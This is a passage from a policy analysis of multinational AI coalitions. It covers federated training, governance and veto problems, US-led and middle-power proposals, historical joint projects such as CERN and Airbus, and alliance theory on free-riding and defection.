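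Suppose three hospitals have 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 scans, and training at each sets the same model weight to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55 respectively. The new value is the average weighted by number of scans, 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.52.

The best evidence comes from American government laboratories. In *From Pilots to Production*, Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 7 billion weights trained on chemistry problems across four supercomputers. Each site had different problems, such as reactions at one and molecular properties at another. After eight rounds, the shared model did better than any site's own model, which is the result allies with different specialities would want.

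In another project, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories trained models with up to 70 billion weights on public scientific papers. They then moved the system to classified machines and used it on proprietary data held at all three. The laboratories exchanged only weights. However, all three belong to the same government department, which can settle disputes about access.

The international evidence is much thinner. Abecassis and colleagues cite a partnership between the University of Bristol and GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, as proof that countries can already pool compute without centralising sensitive data. The university's July 2025 announcement, *UK-France Summit*, commits the partners only to working together on assessing federated learning, among other subjects. The UK government's *Millions to benefit from sci tech deal between UK and France* puts the funding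 at £894,000, which would buy fewer than 40 chips at the price per chip that xAI paid for Colossus.

*Placing the Control Plane* (Wright, Day and colleagues, 2026) reported a working test in November, but it linked two machines in Bristol with one in Cambridge and none in France. The machines trained a small model to recognise images. Two had AI chips and finished their part of each round in seconds, then waited about nine minutes for the third, which had none. Those two were idle for nearly 90% of the run. Wright and colleagues mismatched the machines on purpose, so allies with similar data centres should lose far less time.

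Their test also revealed a scheduling problem. Users of public supercomputers queue for a machine and get it for a limited period, which is 24 hours on Bristol's Isambard-AI. Three machines may start at different times, but the coordinating server has to run throughout. Wright and colleagues rented a small Amazon server in London to do the coordinating. They consider a neutral location acceptable because the server receives updates but no raw data. States might not regard an American company's server as neutral, since it is subject to the CLOUD Act. A member could host the server in its own institution, but the others would have to trust that member.

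The updates can also reveal secrets. Kotevska and colleagues note that an attacker can sometimes use them to reconstruct training examples or find out whether a particular record was in the data. One defence, secure aggregation, hides the separate updates from the server. Suppose Britain's update for one weight is 3 and Japan's is 5, and the two agree on a secret number, 100. Britain adds it and sends 103, while Japan subtracts it and sends −95. The server learns only that the total is 8. But Japan can subtract its own 5 from the total to get Britain's 3. The total reveals little about any one participant when there are a hundred hospitals, but in a coalition of three states, any two could work out the third's update.

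Differential privacy gives stronger protection by adding random noise, but it usually makes the model less accurate. Kotevska and colleagues say that newer methods lose less accuracy but have been tested only in controlled settings, not on frontier-scale systems in use. They also found that federations most often fail because institutions cannot coordinate contracts, approvals and incentives.

Federated learning suits medical research better than intelligence work because every site receives the finished model, including any training data the model has memorised. Britain could keep its sonar recordings at home but would still have to decide which allies may see a model trained on them.

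### Who decides what the model does

Members must agree on what a shared model should be able to do, even if it is built entirely from public text. One member may want it to excel at finding software flaws, while another may want to leave that skill out for fear that the model will be stolen. A single set of weights cannot satisfy both. Members must also decide who may use the model and whether armies may use it to choose targets.

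Abecassis and colleagues leave the founding members to decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish it. A member with a veto can stop a use that all the others want if one organisation runs the model for everyone, but not if every member has a copy.

States that lend troops to a coalition have long dealt with a similar conflict by restricting what the troops may do, as some NATO members did with their pilots in 1999. In Afghanistan, the German parliament kept most German troops in Kabul and the north, away from the heaviest fighting. NATO's commanders had to plan around dozens of such restrictions. At a summit in Riga in 2006, allies agreed to relax some of them and to help one another in emergencies. The restrictions caused resentment, but the commander could send Canadian or British soldiers to the south instead, whereas a coalition with only one frontier model has no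 substitute if that model's use is restricted.

Jointly built weapons are therefore a closer comparison. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build the Eurofighter together, and each can hold up exports. Germany blocked a British sale to Saudi Arabia for years before dropping its objection in January 2024. Vetoes become more of a problem as membership grows. If each of eight members had an independent 90% chance of accepting a proposed use, all eight would accept it only 43% of the time, but a majority would accept it more than 99% of the time.

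The most workable compromise is probably to pretrain one general model together and let each member adapt its own copy. Germany could train its copy to refuse targeting requests, while France adapted another for its army. Each country would then restrict only its own use, as it does with its troops. The members would still have to agree on the pretraining data, and a country that opposed autonomous weapons would have helped build a model that a partner could use in them. It could ask for a promise about how the partner would use its copy, but it would struggle to check whether the partner kept it.

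This compromise fits a middle-power pool, whose members would pay for the model together. In a US-led pool, the American owner and government would make most of these decisions, and allies could only accept or refuse the terms. Middle powers would face the same argument over each new version of the model, because every member could use its veto again.

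## Proposed and existing joint AI projects

A joint AI project needs a way to settle disputes between its members before it trains a model. Plans that include the United States mostly leave the final decision to Washington, while plans without the United States divide control among governments of similar power, which must also provide most of the funding.

### Plans led by the United States

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposed the fullest plan for a US-led pool, a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU members. Together they would pay for clusters that Belfield expected to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The clusters would be in the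 United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

Belfield considered three ways of making decisions: unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, as at the World Bank. He thought the US government was unlikely to accept any of them, since each risked deadlock or the US being outvoted. In his plan, the US government decides after consulting its partners. Allies can negotiate terms before they join, and can later object or leave. The F-35 fighter programme works in a similar way. Allies such as Britain and Norway share the costs, and those that pay more get more technology and earlier deliveries.

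The partnership would grow in five steps:

1. Members agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because other buyers will already have taken the current one.
2. They build a cluster, train one frontier model and give members access to it.
3. If the pilot works, they buy the following generation of chips and train a larger model.
4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps for a time to nobody else, which draws private developers into it.
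5. The partnership lets rivals such as China monitor some of its work, to reassure them that it has no secret training runs.

Members would use the model over the internet or, if security were good enough, receive the weights through licensed organisations in each country. Belfield compares this to a plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection. Inspecting weights would be harder because, unlike uranium, they can be copied.

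He also ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, and second on security. It came last on feasibility, and so far no government has adopted the plan.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a much less ambitious "compute coalition", a loose network of democracies without a formal organisation or a joint model. Members would approve one another's data-centre investments faster, agree on common testing rules, invest together in critical minerals and do joint research on AI safety. They might also get preferential access to American chips, under rules they had helped negotiate. Companies would pay for and own most of the data centres.

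This coalition mainly pools room to build data centres. The United States generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and China about 9,500. Adding India and the main American allies nearly triples the American figure, to well above China's. Spreading data centres over several countries might also reduce public opposition in each. But electricity follows the sum rule only in theory, because spare power in Norway adds nothing until someone builds a data centre there.

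Pax Silica is the only US-led scheme that already exists. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington research institute. Two non-democracies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, were the eighth and ninth to join (Hudson Institute, 2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues would rather not depend heavily on the Gulf, partly because of its ties to China and war. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

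The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The American export order of 12 June still kept Europeans from using Fable 5 then. Signing the declaration evidently gave the EU no claim on American models, and nothing in Pax Silica's stated aims would have given it one. The initiative's members coordinate supply-chain policy but have not pooled any compute or models.

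Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that ten of the signatories signed a second declaration in San Francisco in November and proposed five working groups, including one on the adoption of advanced AI and one on technology security. Japan, South Korea, Britain and India were among the ten, but the EU was not. The State Department had said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full sum equals about three hours of the $670 billion in spending that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect from the largest American technology companies in 2026.

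### Plans for middle powers

The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues is less specific than Belfield's proposal and names neither the members nor a total budget. Each country would contribute money, compute, data or staff, and receive rights to the models in proportion to its contribution. Governments would supervise the project, but appointed leaders would run it so that it would not have to wait for every member to agree.

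They adapted their comparison of the alternatives from *An Airbus for AI* (2025), by the Public AI Network, and added a multinational partnership. Besides the weaknesses of closed imports and open models, they point out that a country backing a national champion pays for infrastructure that its neighbours are also building. They also expect a partnership to share its models more widely than a single state would, because members with different interests would find it hard to agree on withholding a model from everyone else.

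Several middle-power plans borrow the name or the structure of Airbus, the European aircraft maker. In Leicht's "Moonshot", governments carry the early risk, own the resulting company and later sell part of it to investors. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and leave places open for Britain, Japan and South Korea, which he thinks are too close to Washington to join reliably. Other countries could buy guaranteed access but would have no vote.

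The Moonshot's founders would run it like an American AI company. It would absorb useful teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere without keeping their existing structures. Each government would appoint a "project czar", a senior politician who explains the project to the government and the government's firmest requirements to the project, but does not manage the research. Leicht's main items add up to roughly the $500 billion he proposes:

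| Item, over four years | Estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Support for households, industry and host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Compute to use until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion |
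| Total | $486–511 billion |

The second item would keep voters from turning against the project, and Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes". The budget comes to roughly half a percent of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia each year. Governments have borrowed on this scale before. In 2025 Germany alone approved a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects, although it will spend the money over 12 years.

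Brookings recommends that middle powers share only what needs to be done at scale and concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where customers care more about security and legal control than about price. This avoids competing with China in robotics and industrial automation, where Chinese firms are already strong. Brookings also considers scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each too small to change much, so its plan still requires governments to give up some of their own projects.

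In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose a still smaller project, in which a few middle powers and public-interest organisations would build and own AI infrastructure together within 36 months. They suggest starting with trade in green energy, putting a value on nature, and monitoring biological threats. A coalition can do this kind of work with a model some way behind the best.

The six larger plans differ most in who makes the decisions and whether there is a joint model at all:

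| Plan and status | Members | What they pool | Who decides | Who pays | Who gets the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership (proposed 2024) | United States, democratic allies, companies | Money, chips, researchers, energy | US government, after consulting | Governments and companies | Members, through internet access or licensed weights |
| Compute coalition of Phillips-Robins and colleagues (proposed 2026) | United States and other democracies | Sites, electricity, capital, supply chains | Each government | Mostly companies | No joint model |
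| Pax Silica (active since December 2025) | 25 signatories, led by the United States | Supply-chain policy, some investment | Governments, by agreement | Largely unsettled | No joint model |
| *Blueprint* of Abecassis and colleagues (proposed 2025) | Middle powers | Compute, researchers, data, money | Appointed leaders under government oversight | Members | Members, probably under licence |
| Leicht's Moonshot (proposed 2026) | EU, Canada and Australia at first | Everything a frontier developer needs | The company's founders, with government envoys | Mostly treasuries | Members' governments and industries first |
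| Brookings' plan (proposed 2026) | Middle powers, some of them also in Pax Silica | Only what needs scale | Each government, outside the shared parts | Members | Critical and regulated industries |

### Does a coalition have to match American spending?

Abecassis and colleagues write that matching American or Chinese investment is "neither feasible nor necessary" in the short term. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which spent less than the leaders and produced somewhat weaker but comparable models. They argue that a partnership could do the same if it spent carefully and bet on new research methods. Even if it fell short of the frontier, its members would still have data centres, trained staff and good datasets.

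Leicht thinks that a cheaper project would be a waste of money, because it would produce only another fast follower. He accepts bets on new methods as part of a larger plan. But if a much better method exists, he expects a frontier company with more chips and more researchers to find it first.

The *Blueprint* contains these projections of hardware costs:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
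| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These estimates cover one training run and one cluster, and a developer may need several of each. Abecassis and colleagues extrapolated them from past trends, and note that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. Their estimates already look low. According to Leicht, Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent the Colossus cluster. That is $15 billion a year, nearly three times what the *Blueprint* expected the leading cluster of 2026 to cost to build.

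The bigger problem is that a developer needs compute for much more than its final training run, including experiments, post-training, and AI agents for its own researchers. At the price per chip in Leicht's budget, $20.6 billion would buy about 210,000 Blackwell-class chips, or around half a million H100 equivalents. OpenAI was using more than three times that much compute at the end of 2025, though a large part of it served customers.

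Chinese developers are the best evidence on the other side. Brookings cites estimates that private AI investment in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. Yet by December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best American ones. The real spending ratio is smaller, because the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's spending, and the achievement is less independent than it looks, because Chinese companies have learned a lot from American models. Their progress still shows that a developer can get close to the frontier with far less than American spending.

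This supports the *Blueprint* on cost but exposes a problem in its argument. DeepSeek and Mistral are fast followers, and the *Blueprint* rejects following as a strategy because governments may restrict the best models, and the gap may then widen. Abecassis and colleagues therefore need a way for a project that is near the frontier to reach it without a leader's budget, but they only have examples of developers getting near.

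Leicht's budget may also be too small for his own purpose. Three million Blackwell-class chips have about the computing power of 7 million H100s, four times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as the supply of chips has recently, it will pass 7 million H100 equivalents in the middle of 2027 and approach 70 million by the end of 2029, while the Moonshot is still being built. Growth may well slow before then, and a project with few customers can put most of its chips into research. Even so, $500 billion seems more likely to get the project to the frontier once, which Leicht thinks possible about two years after launch, than to keep it there for four years.

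The value of a near miss matters more for Leicht than for Abecassis and colleagues. If a near miss is worthless, a budget that turns out too small wastes hundreds of billions of dollars. But the Chinese models suggest that a near miss is useful, in which case a government can start with less and see how far it gets.

Nobody is close to paying for the Moonshot. "In the real world, none of this will happen," Leicht writes in his essay. A reply by guywj in *The Future's Not Set* praises the essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. In the interview that Reed summarises, Leicht instead prefers a division of labour in which the United States builds frontier models and its allies supply components, manufacturing and data centres. He also expects the Moonshot's cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

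### What Europe has built

Europe already pools public compute through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU and a group of European countries set up in 2018 to buy supercomputers. The EU usually pays up to half the price of a large machine and receives a matching share of its computing time. The host country and its partners cover the rest. Jupiter is one of these machines, and France is to host another of the same class, Alice Recoque.

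EuroHPC had also selected 19 "AI Factories" by October 2025. These are mostly supercomputing centres with extra AI chips and advisers, where start-ups and researchers can apply for computing time. EuroHPC has rules for dividing costs and computing time, so it has solved two problems that any coalition would face. But a frontier training run would displace most users of several machines, as it would at Jupiter.

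The EU's AI gigafactories are supposed to be large enough for that kind of work, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Their progress so far is a fair measure of how quickly European institutions can act together:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The European Commission announces the gigafactories |
| June 2025 | It receives 76 non-binding expressions of interest |
| December 2025 | It is still preparing the formal call for proposals |
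| June 2026 | No construction has begun |
| 30 July 2026 | The tender opens, for up to seven sites |
| Early 2027 | The Commission expects to choose the winners |

The last date comes from EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026), published in late October. Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five gigafactories by 2027. If the winners need the usual two to three years to build, the first will open in 2029 or 2030.

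OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, moved much faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it received its first Nvidia chips in the same month the Commission received the 76 expressions of interest. By December 2025 it was running about 100,000 of them, as many as a gigafactory is meant to have. Abilene had a head start because it was already under construction in 2024, but its first phase still took only about 16 months from the start of construction. It got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying.

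The delay greatly reduces the share of the world's compute that the EU could have. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be about 39 times larger in early 2029 than when the Commission made its announcement. The gigafactories will have better chips than anyone could buy in 2025, which partly makes up for the delay. All seven together would have about 700,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Leicht wants for one project. The gigafactories would also belong to separate consortia with their own customers.

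European governments can build quickly when they are frightened enough. Leicht cites the gas shortage of 2022, when Germany built liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months. But Germany was buying a familiar technology and did not need other countries to approve the sites, whereas the gigafactories have to satisfy the Commission, national governments and private investors. The tender also made countries compete for sites before anyone had decided what they would train together.

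### CERN, Airbus, Intelsat and ITER

Supporters of joint AI projects often point out that states have built difficult technology together before. Their four favourite examples took very different lengths of time:

| Project | Starting point | First working result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat (communications satellites) | President Kennedy's invitation, 1961 | Early Bird satellite, 1965 | 4 |
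| Airbus (airliners) | Agreement between three governments, 1967 | A300 in airline service, 1974 | 7 |
| CERN (particle physics) | Louis de Broglie's proposal, 1949 | First accelerator, 1957 | 8 |
| ITER (nuclear fusion) | US–Soviet summit, 1985 | None yet; research due to start in 2034 | 49, if on time |

Intelsat was the quickest because one member already had most of the technology. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to develop a satellite system with other countries. Comsat ordered the Early Bird satellite from an American manufacturer several months before the first members signed the Intelsat agreement in August 1964. Comsat managed the system for the members and began with 61% of the shares and votes. The other members paid for the rest and got telephone and television links that few of them could have built alone. European governments disliked the American majority,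 and a new agreement in 1973 reduced it.

For AI, the equivalent would be allies buying a stake in a leading American developer's next cluster. That would be far quicker than setting up Belfield's new partnership, and it would start with people who have trained frontier models. The allies would have to accept American control at first and bargain for a greater say later. A middle-power pool has no member that could fill Comsat's role.

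Airbus is closer to what the middle powers want, since it began as a challenge to American companies that dominated the market. France, West Germany and Britain agreed to develop an airliner in 1967. Britain withdrew in 1969, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings. Airbus dropped its plan to use a new Rolls-Royce engine and fitted American ones, which airlines already trusted. In the same way, an AI project could buy Nvidia chips and concentrate on the model, though it would then depend on American permission to buy more.

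The governments that backed Airbus also had to be patient. It sold few aircraft in its first years and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. The governments could wait because an airliner sells for decades, and the A300 stayed in production until 2007. Leicht, by contrast, expects the Moonshot's first frontier model to help "for about three months". Funding the Moonshot the way governments funded Airbus would therefore mean paying for a long series of models, most of which would be out of date before they earned back their cost.

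CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pooled money. Each member pays according to its national income and has one vote on the council. A coalition could copy both rules easily. Belfield also likes that CERN's members decided separately whether to fund each larger accelerator, because they could build trust before they risked more.

In 1952, CERN's engineers were planning an accelerator when they visited Brookhaven, an American laboratory, and learned a better way to focus the beam. They changed the design and got more than twice the energy they had planned. The machine started in 1959 and was briefly the most powerful in the world. A joint AI project would need the same freedom to throw out its plans, but it would be much less likely to learn a better method from its rivals, because they treat their methods as trade secrets. Belfield also objects to the comparison with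 CERN, arguing that even adversaries can work together on particle physics because it has little military use, while frontier AI is too useful to armies and spies for that.

ITER is an example of what a joint AI project should avoid. Its members are the EU, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and India. They contribute mainly by making parts, and several of them wanted to make the same advanced components so that their own industries would learn to produce them. The partners spent years on the design and then argued over whether to build in France or Japan. Later, large sections of the reactor vessel arrived with edges too uneven to weld together as planned. A coalition that let each member build a data centre to its own specifications, with its own suppliers, would risk the same problems. Leicht accepts some of this risk by allowing extra sites for political reasons.

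Belfield's preferred comparison, the F-35, was also slow. Lockheed Martin won the contract in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Belfield calls the programme notorious for delays and cost overruns. Having one lead country and one main contractor evidently does not guarantee speed when the product is new and each customer wants something different.

CERN's step-by-step funding would also be harder to manage in AI. CERN's members had years between large accelerators to decide on the next one. Belfield estimates that an AI partnership would face such a decision every one to two years. The EU will have needed about two years just to choose sites for its gigafactories. At that pace, members would still be deciding on one cluster when the next had to be ordered. Governments would have to commit money for several generations of chips at the outset and let the project's managers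 decide when to buy them.

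## Keeping a coalition together

Governments that commit money to several generations of chips have to trust one another for years. During that time, a member may be tempted to let the others pay, and the United States may offer it a better deal outside the coalition. Members of military alliances face similar temptations, and much of the theory about those alliances also applies to AI coalitions.

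### Letting others pay

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), the American economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser treated an alliance's defence as a public good. If NATO deters an attack on western Europe, Luxembourg is safe no matter how much it has paid. So each member buys more defence only as long as the next unit is worth its price to that member alone.

Suppose air-defence batteries cost $5 billion each and protect two neighbouring allies at once. The larger ally has more to protect, so it values each battery more:

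| Battery | Value to the larger ally | Value to the smaller ally | Value to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 billion | $6 billion | $16 billion |
| Second | $8 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| Third | $6 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| Fourth | $4 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |

The larger ally buys three batteries. The smaller one would have bought one on its own, but because its ally already has three, it buys none and gets $13 billion of protection for free. The two also buy too few batteries between them. A fourth would be worth $6 billion to them together, more than its price, but neither will pay for it alone.

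The model predicts that large members will pay more than their share of the cost. In 1964, NATO's larger economies did spend a higher proportion of their income on defence. Todd Sandler and John Forbes found in 1980 that this pattern had weakened since the late 1960s, when NATO began to rely more on conventional forces. Tanks mostly protect the country that owns them, so members had more reason to buy their own.

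A joint AI model can also give its owners a private benefit, because whoever runs it can refuse access to a country that has not paid. Suppose the costs and values in the table apply to four data centres for a joint project. The larger ally pays $13 billion of the $20 billion and the smaller one pays $7 billion. The larger ally gains $15 billion after costs, compared with $9 billion if it builds three data centres alone. The smaller ally gains $8 billion, compared with $1 billion alone. Both are therefore willing to pay, so they build the fourth. Brookings recommends a "contribution-for-access" rule of this kind, under which members that provide money, energy, data or purchases get corresponding rights to the shared infrastructure.

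The threat to withhold a model is weaker if the excluded country has a good alternative. If the smaller ally can download an open-weight model worth $10 billion to it, the joint model adds only $5 billion, so the ally will not pay $7 billion for it. Some benefits also reach countries that do not contribute. A repair for a software flaw protects countries that did not help to find it, and American developers might cut their prices for all foreign customers once they face a new competitor. Governments may also be reluctant to exclude an ally. France would hesitate to deny a model to a Belgian power company if a failure there could black out French towns. Free-riding should still be a smaller problem for a joint model than for deterrence, unless the members publish the weights.

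### Protection in exchange for autonomy

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that allies want the same thing. James Morrow argued in *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991) that in many alliances a weak state gets security while a strong one gets autonomy, meaning more freedom to pursue its own aims. In return for security, the weak state might offer military bases or follow the strong one's foreign policy. Morrow found that these unequal alliances tended to last longer than alliances between equals.

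The US-led pool is a bargain of this kind. Allies hope for chips, models and military protection. In return, the United States gets sites for data centres, minerals and help in restricting China. The Netherlands has already contributed a great deal. Since 2019, under American pressure, it has kept the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

The concessions that members make can cause trouble at home. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines were protesting in November against a Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. In 1991, the Philippine Senate ended a similar bargain by voting 12 to 11 against a new lease for the American naval base at Subic Bay, and the Americans left the following year. Samson (2026), in *What Canada Knows About American Power*, concludes from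 Canada's long experience of living beside the United States that smaller powers cannot manage alone but that integration "will not always be benign".

In AI, the ally often makes concessions before it receives the benefits. It may spend years approving and connecting a data centre, while Washington can suspend access to a model in a day. An ally should therefore try to get benefits as it makes concessions, for example by receiving a delivery of chips for each site it approves.

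Morrow's theory suggests that a middle-power pool would be hard to keep together, because all its members want more independence from Washington and none has any to spare. They can still trade other things, such as access to Australian sites in exchange for Canadian researchers, but no member has a frontier model to offer the rest.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two fears allies have about each other. Abandonment means that an ally leaves or fails to help when needed. Entrapment means being dragged into an ally's quarrel over interests one does not share. Snyder pointed out that reducing one fear tends to worsen the other. A firm promise reassures an ally, but it also makes that ally bolder and its quarrels harder to avoid.

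Members of a middle-power pool would have both fears. The EU might worry that Britain or Australia would accept an American offer and leave it with an unfinished project. South Korea, which relies on American troops for its defence, might worry about suffering for another member's dispute with Washington. If Canada fell out with Washington over trade, for example, Washington might retaliate by refusing chips to the whole project. Leicht does not count on South Korea, Japan or Britain, partly because they need American security guarantees.

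The pool's rules would have to balance these fears. Under the Brookings proposal, members could keep their partnerships with American and Chinese companies as long as they did not divert shared assets or endanger the coalition's security. This lowers the risk of entrapment, but it would also make leaving easier for a member that already has a large American partnership.

### When Washington makes an offer

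Suppose three middle powers each promise $30 billion to a joint project, in three yearly instalments. A frontier model of their own would be worth $50 billion to each. These invented figures show what each member can expect before anyone has paid:

| | All three stay | One leaves and two continue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 30% |
| Expected value to each remaining member | $40 billion | $15 billion |
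| Cost to each remaining member | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Expected gain | $10 billion | −$15 billion |

Washington now offers one member chips, data centres or model access if it leaves the coalition. That member does better by accepting if the package is worth more than $10 billion to it. The other two would then expect to lose $15 billion each by continuing, so they stop as well, and an offer worth just over $10 billion has ended a $90 billion project.

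The offer may cost Washington much less than it is worth to the member, because an export licence costs the US government almost nothing and American companies would pay for the data centres and earn money from them. Washington can also combine the offer with threats. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security relationships to discourage members, or use its legal framework for semiconductor tariffs. A threatened loss of $5 billion would halve the package Washington needs to offer.

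Leicht thinks Washington would most likely target a close ally such as Britain, offering large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* argues that such "divide and conquer" pressure on individual members gives Washington more leverage than negotiating with a cohesive bloc.

The other members could outbid Washington. If Washington offered $20 billion, each of them could pay the tempted member $5 billion to match the offer and still expect to gain $5 billion. But then every member would have a reason to say it was considering leaving.

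The target should also ask whether Washington would keep its promise. Once the pool has collapsed, the United States has less reason to be generous, and the controls of June 2026 showed how quickly it can withdraw a model. If a member sees a 40% chance of losing promised access worth $30 billion, the promise is worth $18 billion to it. A cautious government would ask for chips it can own before giving up its place in the project.

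### Making it expensive to leave

Leicht's main remedy is to commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form that a departing member cannot take back. In the example, this matters a great deal:

| Each member has paid | Offer needed if leavers get refunds | Offer needed if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
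| $20 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| $30 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |

Committed money also limits the damage if a member does leave. If each member has already spent $20 billion, the remaining two would have to pay another $10 billion each for a 30% chance of a model worth $50 billion. That chance is worth $15 billion, so they would carry on. If they could get their money back, they would take it and stop.

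This remedy works better for cash than for the other resources. A member that leaves the coalition leaves behind the money it paid into a jointly owned company, but it can switch off a data centre on its own soil, and its researchers can go home. The coalition could ask each member to pay for chips in another member's territory, but it would be hard to get a parliament to agree, especially when nobody yet knows whether the partners will stay.

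Leicht would also stop governments from cashing in their shares in the project's company early, so a member that left would lose its initial investment. If each member's shares would be worth $20 billion after a success, they add $16 billion to the value of staying when the chance of success is 80%, but only $6 billion when it is 30%. The shares therefore give members much less reason to stay once they begin to doubt the project.

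A third possibility is staged access, in which members would receive each new model only while they kept paying. Brookings would make access to shared models and subsidised compute depend on continued contributions. But the early models would be the weakest. Leicht expects the first one to be a few months behind the frontier, so a member that left for an American model might get something better straight away. Staged access also fails if each member has a copy of the weights, since a defector could keep using the last version it received.

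Money paid at the start is the strongest of the three remedies because it works before the project has produced anything. Staged access becomes useful later, once the models are good enough that members would not want to lose them. None of the three helps much against a change of government. Leicht expects AI to become less popular while the project is being built, and a new leader who campaigned against it might leave the coalition even at a financial loss.

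### "Duplicative initiatives"

The draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026 suggests how Washington might put the choice to its partners (the Jerusalem Post carries the report as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*). The letter is addressed to the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI opportunity in June, a wider group than Pax Silica's members. It warns that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", urges countries to "choose deliberately", and rules out "duplicative initiatives".

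The department declined to comment on the draft letter, which was undated and might still change. By early December, there was no public sign that the department had sent it.

The immediate concern was Kazakhstan, a possible source of critical minerals and the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described the American pressure on Kazakhstan in September. The report does not show that officials had a middle-power project in mind.

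If Washington did apply the wording to such a project, most of the likely members would have to choose between the project and Pax Silica. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) includes the EU, Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea in its June list of members, but not Canada. Leicht counts Australia among the three most likely founders of a middle-power project, but Bureaucracy Times lists it among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco declaration in November.

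For now, a country would lose little if it were expelled, because Pax Silica is not legally binding and does not guarantee access to American models. The threat of expulsion would become serious if Washington tied chip licences or model access to membership. These benefits would make Pax Silica more attractive to allies, but also easier to use against a rival project.

### Who gets the data centres

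Disputes can also start among the members themselves. A government that spends billions on a joint project has to show voters what they got for the money, and a data centre or a large contract at home is easy to show. To address this, the European Space Agency has a rule that aims to give companies in each country contracts roughly in proportion to that country's payments. The rule keeps governments willing to pay, but it can send work to a company that is neither the best nor the cheapest.

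If Leicht's three likely founders shared out his 3 million chips by the same rule and paid according to GDP, Australia would host about 210,000, since it has about 7% of their combined economy. Within the EU, Portugal would host about 40,000. Engineers could link such sites for training, but small sites would lack the advantages of a large campus.

According to Brookings, EU countries still compete over where compute goes, whose company leads, who pays, whose data is shared and who gets the jobs. It also notes that Japan and South Korea have unresolved disagreements about trust and technology transfer. It cites Gaia-X as a warning. This European cloud initiative had a standards association and many pilot projects, but little capital and nobody responsible for a finished product. After years of work, Gaia-X had not produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

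A coalition could separate hosting from ownership. Each member would get computing time in proportion to its payments, as in EuroHPC, and the project would build wherever power and permits were available soonest. Brookings proposes that a supermajority decide on large allocations, so that no single country could block them to get a site, and that professionals make the technical decisions.

The one good argument for spreading the sites is that a country hosting all the chips could stop the whole project by leaving. Leicht would put the project's offices in several cities partly for this reason. Three or four large sites would probably give enough protection without a data centre for every member.

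### Lithography and memory as a shield

Middle powers could avoid many of these quarrels by pooling their leverage instead of their AI capability. They already control several chokepoints. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Governments don't have to build a new laboratory to use this leverage, but they have to agree on when to use it.

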